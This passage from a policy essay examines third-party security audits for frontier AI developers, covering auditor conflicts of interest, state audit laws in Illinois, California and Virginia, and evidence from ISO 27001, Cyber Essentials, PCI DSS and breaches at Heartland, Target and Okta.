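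The Irregular case showed that outside testers' own systems also need checking. Anthropic says it has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to monitor the tests as they run.

The objection is strongest against AAL-3, whose auditors would have access to the internals of every model for years. If the invented company let five auditors read its weights, the number of people who could steal them would rise from 12 to 17. The objection is much weaker against a security audit, because auditors can find out who is able to read the weights without reading them themselves. They need the account list, the access logs, the network settings and permission to try to steal a dummy file.

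Even so, auditors would learn where the defences are weak, and their notes would be useful to a thief. The company can limit that risk by keeping the notes on its premises and fixing serious faults before the report goes to anyone else. It could also use these risks as an excuse to keep auditors out. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. They also want a mediator to settle disputes quickly enough to avoid delaying the audit.

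## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

For ISO certificates, SOC 2 reports and the Illinois audit, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an audit firm that criticises a developer may not get next year's contract. Customers, officials and people who could be attacked using stolen model weights have to rely on the result, but they have no say in who does the audit.

### How competition can lower rigour

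A software company that needs a certificate to close a sale wants it quickly and cheaply. An auditor who asks for more evidence delays the certificate and may lose the company the sale, which gives the company a reason to hire a different auditor next year. Standards can fall this way even without bribery, because an auditor anxious to keep a client may accept an explanation that needed more checking.

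Vehicle testing shows the same pressure on a large scale. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied about 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

Concern for reputation may not make an auditor careful, although audit firms can reply that their business depends on their reputation. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from a group that campaigns for AI legislation, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving them. Its failure came to light in 2001, when Enron had to correct several years of accounts, weeks before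 it went bankrupt. A theft of model weights can stay hidden for good, so a careless security audit may never damage the auditor's reputation.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

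- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers returned to some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report that a plant complied when it didn't. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using more honest people.

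The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, a modest effect that came mostly from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations.

The four changes worked as a package, but the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Repeating the measurements may have mattered a great deal, and smoke is easier to remeasure than security. A second team could use the cluster's logs from the day of the audit to check an auditor's count of the accounts that can read a developer's weights, but it could not check in the same way a judgement that the defences would stop a foreign intelligence service. Differences between auditors are also easier to detect across hundreds of plants than across a dozen AI developers.

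### Which auditors find more violations

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring global supply chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

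These are correlations, so part of the difference may come from the factories themselves. For example, a factory that pays for its own audit may be better run. Short and colleagues used statistical controls to reduce this problem, but only random assignment, as in Gujarat, could remove it. Their results are still useful for choosing an audit team. A developer's customers could reasonably ask who paid the auditors, how often the same people have audited the developer, and what training they have had.

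### Assessments ordered by the Federal Trade Commission

Government involvement does not guarantee a thorough audit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, often settles privacy and security cases by requiring the company to undergo outside assessments every two years for 20 years. The FTC imposed this requirement on Facebook in a settlement that became final in 2012, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

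PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. In December 2015, the *Guardian* had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data that an outside app had taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Journalists and a whistleblower exposed the full scandal in March 2018.

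Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, argues that people expected too much of these assessments. The company could describe its own controls, and the assessor could rely heavily on management's statements about them. An assessor could follow the order and still learn little about what outside apps did with users' data.

In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and obtained a stricter order. The assessor must now gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on what managers say. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove the assessor. The assessor reports every quarter to an independent committee of Facebook's board. The FTC made similar changes to its data security orders for other companies. Those orders now require assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions and keep it for the agency.

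The first assessment under the new Facebook order was much more critical. In 2023 the FTC said that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, which together posed substantial risks to the public. Facebook still paid the assessor, so stricter rules on evidence and supervision may help even when the audited company pays. But this is only one case, and the order had also raised the standard that the programme had to meet.

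### The allegations against Delve

The compliance start-up Delve has denied accusations that it fabricated evidence for its clients' audits. If the accusations are true, they show a conflict of interest that rules about auditors and clients would not cover, because a third company acted as an intermediary between them.

*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) gives the account of an anonymous employee of one of Delve's clients, who investigated with people from other clients. After a leak in December 2025, several hundred clients received an email saying that their audit reports were fraudulent and had been in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions and that audit firms then signed them. Over six months, more than 99 per cent of Delve's clients allegedly went to the same two firms. According to IANS Research, the allegations include conclusions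 written before the audit period ended and controls marked effective without evidence of access reviews or logging.

DeepDelver names several AI companies among the clients, including Lovable, which generates software from written instructions, and Bland, which makes AI phone agents. Their inclusion shows why a buyer should ask who prepared a supplier's SOC 2 report as well as who signed it. Being named doesn't show that a client had poor security or knew of any fraud.

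DeepDelver's account of the sale suggests that clients wanted a low price and a quick result. Delve first asked for $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. When the client threatened to go to a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, the testers would have been paid only $30 an hour. The client noticed warning signs but wanted to finish quickly, and it adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them.

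Delve says that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the reports. The Tech reports that in a video on 3 April, Delve's founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, a move one founder described as "parting ways".

This evidence does not establish whether Delve committed fraud, and the coverage from March and April 2026 mentions no finding by a court, a regulator or an accountancy board. Delve says it supplied standard templates, which could explain why many clients had identical policies. If the leaked documents are genuine, templates would not explain why different companies had identical test results or why a conclusion predates the evidence.

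An audit firm that gets nearly all its work through one platform depends on keeping that platform happy, even if losing any single client would hardly matter. Accreditation bodies or accountancy regulators could check for this dependence by asking audit firms where their clients come from.

### Limits on fees, jobs and tenure

The Illinois General Assembly banned the most direct conflicts of interest. A large frontier developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. However, the ban does not mention intermediary companies, and it isn't clear whether a separate consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

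An auditor's largest financial interest may be the hope of being hired again. An auditor who charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a client for five more years has $5 million at stake, even though no single payment depends on the result. A developer that dislikes the first Illinois report can choose another auditor for the second.

Cooling-off periods can apply in both directions. Making people wait before they audit a former employer stops them from judging their own recent work, and making auditors wait before they join a former client stops them from being lenient with a future employer. Long waits are a problem in AI security because many of the people who understand training clusters learned about them at a developer, and making them all wait three years might leave hardly anyone to do the audits.

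Rotation limits how long the same auditors can serve. US law requires the partners who lead the audit of a listed company to change every five years, and EU law generally requires a new audit firm after ten, with some extensions. The factory study supports changing the individuals, but if the new team works for the same firm, the firm still has an incentive to keep the client. Changing the firm addresses this, but another set of outsiders then learns where the developer's defences are weak. A fixed three-year contract that the developer could neither cancel nor renew would remove much of the incentive with fewer changes.

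Pooled payment, as in Gujarat, would make auditors most independent of developers. A public body would charge all the developers, pay the auditors and assign them. Illinois could build on the fee that large developers must pay from 2027 when they file disclosure statements. With so few developers, a completely random draw might assign a firm that knows nothing about a company's hardware, so the body would have to draw from firms with the right skills. It could also choose badly or come under political pressure, but an auditor would not lose work by displeasing a developer.

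### Public inspection of audit firms

A public inspector can check auditors' work without choosing or paying them. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to do this for the auditors of listed companies. Every year it inspects audit firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors select audits and read the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems within 12 months, so the firm has a strong reason to act.

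There is good evidence that inspection improves auditing. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared those firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. Firms open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Inspection access was not assigned at random, so the countries may have differed in other ways.

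*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) examined audits of internal controls, the part of a financial audit that most resembles a security audit. It found that after inspectors criticised more of a firm's work on controls, the firm gave more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts contained errors. Auditors became more willing to report weak controls where something was probably wrong.

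In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB still found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 39 per cent of the audits it reviewed, although it deliberately picks risky ones. Inspectors can also be compromised. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. It used the lists to improve its files before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges that also covered cheating on training exams.

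An inspector's strength also depends on political support. Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) reports that US enforcement against auditors has stalled while investors have had more success in court. In March 2026, Deloitte agreed to finalise a $34 million settlement with shareholders over its audits of an abandoned nuclear power project. Lawsuits are less promising for victims of a cyberattack carried out with stolen model weights, because they would first have to learn where the attacker got the model and then show that a better audit would have prevented the theft.

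No equivalent board inspects AI auditors. Accreditation bodies supervise ISO certifiers, but not the firms that will do the Illinois audits. Illinois officials would struggle to inspect those firms' work themselves, because they can demand only a redacted copy of each report. A small team of inspectors could review every audit, with perhaps a dozen a year, if the law let them read the full reports and the working papers.

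### What California and Virginia have started

California Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry, and SB 813 creates a state designation, "independent verification organisation", for expert auditors. Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit.

Under AB 1405, California's Government Operations Agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires these auditors to have the necessary skills, follow recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and keep their evidence for ten years. Each report must say what the auditor could not examine, including any gaps in access, so it would have to disclose a developer's refusal to show its research cluster.

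Registration requires no exam or minimum experience. An applicant supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a short description of its services and its audit procedures. The registry must carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it. Customers will therefore be able to use it to confirm that an auditor exists and has accepted certain rules, but not that the auditor is competent.

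The agency may investigate after a complaint and can remove an auditor, but it has no duty to inspect auditors' work routinely. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do. That could help in a case like Delve's, where the accusations came from people with inside knowledge. It would do less about a superficial audit, since a client with a favourable report has no reason to complain.

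Accountants are partly exempt from AB 1405. They must register, but they can meet its independence rules by following their profession's existing standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids two sets of rules for the same work, but it also means AB 1405 adds little protection against a careless SOC 2 auditor, who already has to follow those standards.

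SB 813 sets stricter requirements for auditors who want the state's designation. By 1 January 2028, the agency must write criteria covering expertise, methods and conflicts of interest, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It must also have procedures for suspending an organisation, and these must take account of lapses in the organisation's own cybersecurity. This is sensible because auditors will see a developer's weak points. Designated organisations must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, governance and relevant sources of funding.

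| | Illinois Act | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors covered | Those who do the yearly audits of large frontier developers | Those who audit AI controls needed to comply with California law | Those who want a state designation |
| Fees that depend on the result | Banned | No explicit ban | Banned |
| Other financial ties | Banned in either direction | Banned if they could reasonably be expected to impair independence | Criteria due by 2028 |
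| Auditors who used to work for the client | No waiting period, but the report lists conflicts | 12 months, if they had material responsibility for what they would audit | Criteria due by 2028 |
| Auditors who want to work for the client | No waiting period | No job talks during the audit | Criteria due by 2028 |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The client | The client |

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor could apply for a job with a developer within days of signing a favourable report on it.

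Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission on technology to study licensing independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. Transparency Coalition, whose staff testified for the California bills, expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. A licence could require auditors to prove their competence before they start work, which California's registry does not do.

### The objection about fragmented rules

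The Business Software Alliance, the software industry's main trade association, opposed the California bills, warning that state rules would diverge while international standards were still developing. Its letter on SB 813 (2026) argued that California should first decide which uses of AI need an outside audit. It also objected that the bill set few minimum qualifications, and that letting courts treat an audit as relevant evidence might push companies into audits that are supposed to be voluntary. The association's members include OpenAI, which nevertheless supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

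Legislators had already addressed part of the objection. In late August they dropped a planned state commission that would have written its own safety standards. The final law requires the agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing standards and to accept reports prepared for similar requirements. The association is right that this doesn't guarantee alignment. By 2029 an audit firm might have to register in California, hold a licence in Virginia and satisfy the Illinois test of competence. A large accounting firm could easily meet all three requirements, but a ten-person specialist firm might not, and frontier developers most need specialist auditors.

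The claim that the laws are premature is weaker for frontier AI. Illinois has already decided to require outside audits of the largest developers, starting on the day California's criteria are due. The association's best point is its complaint about auditors' qualifications, but this supports a stricter test for auditors rather than no state scheme. The association would prefer international accreditation, but for the AI management standard, the accredited route requires each auditor to have only one year of full-time work with AI.

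### How many qualified auditors there are

Nobody seems to have counted the people qualified to audit a frontier developer's security. Experienced security auditors and people who can test AI models are both fairly common, but an auditor of a research cluster needs to understand both security and AI. California's registry may provide the first official list in 2029, though it will mix these specialists with people who audit hiring tools. The shortage of assessors for defence contractors is only a rough warning, because that scheme had to cover tens of thousands of companies.

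Frontier AI needs far fewer auditors. If 15 developers each needed six auditors for four months a year, the work would take 360 person-months, or 30 people working full time. Rotation, cooling-off periods and a real choice of firms would raise the number, perhaps to 100. Audit firms would have to recruit many of these auditors from the same small group of specialists the developers want to hire, and the developers can usually pay more.

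## Whether certification and audits reduce security breaches

Recruiting a hundred specialist auditors makes sense only if their audits would prevent breaches or at least make them smaller. There is surprisingly little good evidence on whether audits do this, even though organisations have held information security certificates since the 1990s. Nobody seems to have assigned security audits at random, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution audits. Most studies rely on managers' impressions or share prices, and the best of the few that use breach counts are based on American hospitals.

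### Why breach counts mislead

Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, so certified companies can have fewer breaches even if certification prevents none. Suppose careful companies have a 4 per cent chance of a breach each year and careless ones 12 per cent, and a certificate changes neither figure. If 80 per cent of certified companies and 20 per cent of uncertified ones are careful, the breach rate is 5.6 per cent among certified companies and 10.4 per cent among uncertified ones. A certification body could truthfully advertise that its clients' breach rate is little more than half that of uncertified companies.

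Better monitoring distorts the figures in the opposite direction. Suppose 1,000 similar companies obtain a certificate, and the work they do for it halves their breaches. They also install alarms and start reading their logs, so they detect a larger share of the breaches that still occur.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that happen | 100 | 50 |
| Share that the companies notice | 30% | 80% |
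| Breaches on record | 30 | 40 |

The true number of breaches has halved, but the recorded number has risen by a third. A researcher who saw only the last row would conclude that certification had increased breaches. In this example, the recorded number would fall only if the companies noticed fewer than 60 per cent of their breaches in the second year.

Companies also tend to invest in security after a breach. *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) cites research in which breached firms were more likely to invest the following year, and firms that invested were more likely to be attacked later. A survey at a single point in time could therefore find that the companies with the most security have had the most breaches.

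Many breaches are missing from the statistics because nobody notices them or nobody has to report them. Most disclosure laws apply to personal information, so a company that loses a trade secret can often keep quiet about it. Nearly all the evidence below concerns patient records, card numbers and customer data, so whether it applies to model weights is a matter of judgement.

### What companies using ISO/IEC 27001 report

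The largest survey of certified companies is German. For *Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies*, Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues (2021) telephoned 806 companies that held or advertised an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and received 125 usable replies. On a scale from 1 to 5, the companies gave an average score of 4.03 to the statement that the standard had reduced their risk of incidents and 4.35 to the statement that it had made employees more aware of security.

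They were much less positive about effects that would show up in the accounts. Lower internal costs from incidents scored 2.56 and lower insurance premiums only 1.84. One explanation is that a company with few incidents has few costs to cut, and Mirtsch and colleagues stress that the benefit of prevention is hard to see because it consists of things that don't happen. But insurers have money at stake and see many companies' claims. If certificates greatly reduced claims, insurers would probably compete for certified customers by lowering premiums, and these companies had hardly noticed lower premiums.

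Most respondents were responsible for information security at their companies, so they were partly assessing their own work. The survey also had no comparison group and no count of breaches.

*Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001* (Mirtsch, 2023), a second German survey, covered 180 organisations. Of these, 53 used the standard, 20 with a certificate and 33 without one. The text states that users had suffered fewer breaches, but the study's figures show a higher rate among users. Sixteen of the 53 users, or 30 per cent, reported a past incident, compared with 24 per cent of the whole sample. Subtracting the users from the whole sample leaves 28 of 127 organisations, or 22 per cent. Among organisations that answered yes or no, the gap is wider, at 47 per cent of users and 28 per cent of the rest.

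These results don't show that the standard causes breaches, because the sample is small and unrepresentative, and the question did not ask when the incident happened. Some incidents may have happened before the organisation adopted the standard. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because users rated "in response to a concrete occasion" among their weakest reasons for adopting it. Size probably matters, since large organisations attract more attacks and nearly half of the users had more than 1,000 employees, compared with 38 per cent of the full sample. Better detection may matter too, but the replies show no sign of it, as 15 per cent of both the users and the full sample didn't know whether they had had an incident.

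The same survey offers rare but weak evidence of what the outside audit adds to the standard. Certified organisations reported clearly better effects on reputation and sales than those that applied the standard without a certificate. They scored reduced risk of breaches slightly lower, at 3.8 against 4.1, but with groups of 15 and 24 a difference that small could easily be due to chance. These scores are only impressions, but they fit the idea that companies do the security work for their own benefit and get certified to satisfy customers.

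### What investors make of a certificate

Researchers like to use share prices because they are public and exact. In an event study, they use the movement of the whole market to predict how a company's shares should have moved around a given date, and treat the difference between the actual and predicted movement as investors' reaction to the news.

Deane and colleagues applied this method to 111 American announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates between 2005 and 2015. Malliouris and Simpson report that the shares did 0.72 per cent better than expected over two days. The average company in the sample had a market value of almost $37 billion, so its shareholders gained about $260 million. That is far more than an ordinary breach costs, so the expectation of fewer breaches probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Investors may also have expected new customers or taken the certificate as a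 sign of good management.

Malliouris and Simpson then found the opposite. They took 76 certificates, most of them from 2015 to 2018, from the directory of the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand, which also lists companies from many other countries. Over six days around the certification date, the certified companies' shares did on average 1.17 per cent worse than expected. The researchers suggest that investors saw mainly the cost, and that markets outside the United States may react differently.

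The choice of events may explain as much. Deane and colleagues studied companies that had announced their certificates, presumably because the companies thought them newsworthy. Malliouris and Simpson used dates from a directory. Of their 76 certificates, 58 belonged to subsidiaries, and few investors were likely to be watching for those.

Mirtsch and colleagues describe two smaller studies that found no effect. Tejay and Shoraka saw no significant share-price reaction to certificates at 32 American companies. Hsu and colleagues compared 25 certified companies in Europe and the United States with similar uncertified ones and found no benefit in share prices or financial results.

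Investors might also forgive a certified company more easily after a breach. In an online experiment with 202 participants, a certificate from an independent body softened participants' reactions to a breach, although ties between that body and the company's financial auditor could weaken the effect. But research on the share prices of American companies found that the market reacted similarly to breaches at certified and uncertified companies.

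Even a consistent effect on share prices would be weak evidence about security. Malliouris and Simpson describe earlier research in which share prices rose after security investments that a company could exploit commercially and fell after investments that only improved security. By that measure, a developer's heavy spending on protecting its unreleased weights would look like a mistake.

There is very little direct evidence on whether ISO/IEC 27001 reduces breaches. The German comparison of 53 users of the standard with 127 other organisations is probably the most direct, and it can't separate the effect of the standard from the effect of company size.

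### Hospitals that adopt security in name or in practice

American hospitals are easier to study because the law requires them to disclose breaches and detailed data exist on the security technology they buy. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and matched them with 938 breaches.

Hospitals kept spending more on security while breaches kept increasing. One proposed explanation is that some hospitals build security technology into their daily work, while others adopt it symbolically to satisfy outsiders. A hospital in the second group might buy a security product without connecting it to its other systems or training staff to use it.

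A statistical model divided the hospitals into two groups, symbolic and substantive adopters, according to how their likelihood of a breach changed over the years. Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit and part of smaller hospital chains. Across all hospitals, more security technology did not by itself mean fewer breaches. Security spending reduced breaches only among the substantive adopters, and only over time.

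Angst and colleagues never observed whether anyone used the technology, which weakens their finding. They inferred use from the hospitals' characteristics and breach records, so a hospital could be classified as a symbolic adopter partly because it had a bad breach record. A small hospital with little money might also have more breaches for reasons unrelated to symbolic adoption. Still, the result is what one would expect if paper compliance is common, and it suggests that an auditor who confirms only that a product is installed is checking the wrong thing.

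Kwon and Johnson's 2014 study examined the timing and motive of security investment, using data on 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* explains that the study used a model that estimates how different factors change the risk of a breach over time. The main result, which Johnson summarises in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, was that hospitals that invested before a breach later had lower failure rates than those that invested in reaction to one, and got more protection for their money.

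The study also found that external pressure weakened the benefit of investing early, so voluntary investment did more good than investment that regulators had pushed for. This may be because hospitals under pressure buy whatever the rule mentions rather than what they need, which would weaken the case for compulsory audits. But hospitals that invest voluntarily probably also have better managers, and would have had fewer breaches anyway. Compulsory investment can also be worthwhile even if it achieves less than voluntary investment, because a law is aimed at organisations that would otherwise have done nothing.

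### Does declaring compliance help?

From 2011, the US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic records if they declared that they were making "meaningful use" of them. As part of this declaration, a hospital had to state that it had analysed its security risks and corrected the deficiencies it found, which is a small part of a management system. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, compared hospitals that made the declaration with similar hospitals that did not.

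Hospitals that made the declaration had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Their accidental breaches by staff first rose and later fell. Making the declaration was not linked to malicious breaches by insiders.

The rise and fall in accidents resembles the invented example above, in which companies start noticing what they used to miss, but it might also reflect staff struggling with unfamiliar software. The result on malicious insiders is the most discouraging for AI developers, because a researcher who sells model weights would be one. Such breaches are rare in any sample, however, so a modest effect would be easy to miss. The hospitals also made these declarations themselves, and the government later checked only some of them, so a yearly outside audit might reduce breaches more.

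*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals and treated breaches and compliance as separate outcomes that can influence each other. Compliance was associated with a real improvement in security at hospitals with immature security operations, but made no difference to breaches at mature ones.

Audits plausibly help organizations with weak security practices the most. A hospital that has never reviewed who can open its records will find something to fix the first time it does, while one that already reviews access every month will learn little from a requirement to do so. If the same holds for AI, a general security audit would help a start-up with 30 employees more than it would help OpenAI or Google. To be of much use to the largest developers, an audit would have to test things that their own teams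 don't.

There is better evidence that security controls reduce breaches than that certification does. Researchers who surveyed Israeli firms had to account for companies investing in security after breaches. To do this, they used the firms' answers about a cybersecurity directive, which could lead a company to add controls for reasons unrelated to its own history of attacks. After this correction, and after allowing for some firms being more attractive targets, they found that firms with more security controls were less likely to suffer a breach. The method works only if the directive affected breaches solely through the controls. If it also made firms more honest about incidents, for instance, the true benefit would be larger than the estimate.

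### Cyber Essentials and the insurance figure

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 as a minimum standard for companies that bid for certain public contracts. It prescribes five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and prompt software updates. Companies renew their certificates every year. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire that an assessor reviews, and for Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests its systems. The scheme requires no risk assessment or management review, so it is closer to a list of controls than to a management system.

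The five controls work against simple attacks when companies apply them properly. Researchers at Lancaster University examined 200 known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet with readily available tools, and judged that the controls would wholly or partly block nearly all of them in the small companies they studied. Their research doesn't establish how many certificate holders apply the controls properly.

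The most quoted evidence on the certificates themselves is insurance data publicised by the British government, according to which organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92 per cent fewer claims than those without. The government owns the scheme, and its delivery partner, IASME, earns money from certificates, so neither is a neutral source. The figure usually appears without the number of policies behind it or any adjustment for company size and industry.

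A 92 per cent reduction means that if uncertified companies make 25 claims per 1,000 policies, certified ones make 2. Selection alone could not easily produce a gap that large. In the example of careful and careless companies, the careless ones were three times as likely to have a breach. Even if every certified company were careful and every uncertified one careless, the certified group would have only two thirds fewer breaches. For selection to explain the full 92 per cent, careless companies would have to be more than twelve times as risky as careful ones.

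But not every breach leads to an insurance claim. Small British companies that certify their whole organisation can get a limited insurance policy included with the certificate. A firm that didn't seek insurance may forget it has a policy, or find that the policy doesn't cover its loss. If the certified group includes many such firms, they would lower its claim rate without being any safer. An easy test would be to compare certified and uncertified companies of the same size that bought the same policy, and publish the results. Until someone does, the claims figure is decent evidence that certified companies have fewer costly incidents, but it can't reliably show how many incidents certification prevents.

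Malliouris and Simpson also looked at share prices after 145 Cyber Essentials awards to large listed companies or their subsidiaries. The average gain was 1.06 per cent over six days, but it fell to 0.30 per cent when they limited the influence of extreme cases, and some of their statistical tests showed no effect. Employment services and defence companies received a third of the awards, and both often depend on government contracts that require the certificate. The method is also noisy. For example, shares in the outsourcing company Capita did 4.1 per cent better than expected around the day in December 2017 when one of its subsidiaries renewed its certificate, but a routine renewal is very unlikely to have been the reason.

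### The payment card standard

The card companies' standard, PCI DSS, applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. It is much more prescriptive than ISO/IEC 27001, with more than 200 detailed requirements under 12 headings. The largest merchants and processors generally need a yearly assessment, usually by an outside assessor, while smaller ones fill in a questionnaire. A business that doesn't comply can face fines and higher fees and has to pay for much of the damage if thieves steal its card data.

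Verizon, the American telecoms company, both assesses companies against the payment card security standard and investigates breaches. It said in its 2015 payment security report that none of the breached companies its investigators had examined over ten years was fully compliant when breached. Card companies and assessors often cite this as proof that the standard works.

Low compliance in general can't explain that result. Verizon found that about 55 per cent of the companies it checked between their yearly assessments were fully compliant in 2016, and about 28 per cent in 2019. If half of all companies comply and compliance makes no difference, the chance that none of 20 breached companies complied is about one in a million. Even if only 28 per cent comply, it is about one in 700.

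The comparison is also unfair because investigators search more thoroughly than ordinary assessors. An investigator arrives after a theft, knows that something failed and has weeks to trace it. With more than 200 requirements, there is nearly always one that the company missed. An ordinary assessor works from samples and has no known failure to trace. If investigators spent as long on companies that had never had a breach, they might find that hardly any of those fully complied either.

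If every breach is taken as proof that the company had fallen out of compliance, no breach can count against the standard, and a customer deciding whether to trust a company that passed last month learns nothing. More usefully, Verizon's 2015 report found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant when checked less than a year after a successful assessment. On that evidence, a yearly pass is a poor guide to the state of a company's controls six months later.

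### Three breaches at companies that had passed

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for American shops and restaurants. Its assessors confirmed in April 2008 that it complied with the card standard. In January 2009 it announced that thieves had been recording card data inside its network, and prosecutors later put the number of cards at about 130 million. The attackers had entered through a flaw in an eight-year-old web form on its corporate site, then spent months working their way from the corporate network to the separate payment network.

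The payment network was in scope. An assessor who concentrates on payment systems can overlook a route like the one the attackers took into it, although the standard also covers connected systems. Years of internal and external audits had failed to find the flaw, so if anyone tested the form, they passed it. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the breach and reinstated it a few weeks later. Heartland's chief executive complained that the assessors' reports had given the company false comfort.

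The retailer Target passed its payment card security assessment in September 2013. Between late November and mid-December, thieves took the details of about 40 million cards from its tills. They had got into the network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Target's recently installed detection software raised alarms about the thieves' programs while there was still time to prevent much of the theft, but nobody acted on the alarms.

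The standard covered monitoring of the card systems and their separation from the part of the network that contractors used. The assessors' full report isn't public, so outsiders know that Target passed overall but not how the assessors tested either control. An assessor could have correctly confirmed that the detection software was running and that staff received its alerts without learning whether staff would act on them. Testing that would have required setting off an alert and observing the response.

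Okta, which sells login services to other companies, held both an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 type 2 report when an intruder gained access to its customer support system for almost three weeks in September and October 2023. An employee had signed in to a personal Google account on a work laptop, and the password of a software account for the support system had been saved to that Google account. The intruder took files belonging to 134 customers and used some of them to hijack sessions at five. Customers noticed the intrusion before Okta did. The password company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta took about two more weeks to find the cause, partly because its staff were searching the wrong kind of log entry.

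It is unclear whether Okta's certificate covered its support system. Okta described that system as separate from its main service, which is what most customers would care about when reading the certificate. If auditors did examine the support system, they may have found password and logging rules that were adequate on paper. Few auditors would think to check whether employees' browsers were copying work passwords to personal accounts.

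These three cases can't show how often audits fail, because breaches that audits prevented are never reported. They do show that the failures have different causes. A wider audit scope might have helped at Okta and more thorough testing at Heartland, while Target needed an incident-response drill.

### Breach lists and AI companies

Certifiers sometimes argue that certified companies are missing from lists of famous breaches. PECB, which sells training and certification, makes this claim in the title of its article *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. The article encourages companies to get certified to reduce or eliminate breaches.

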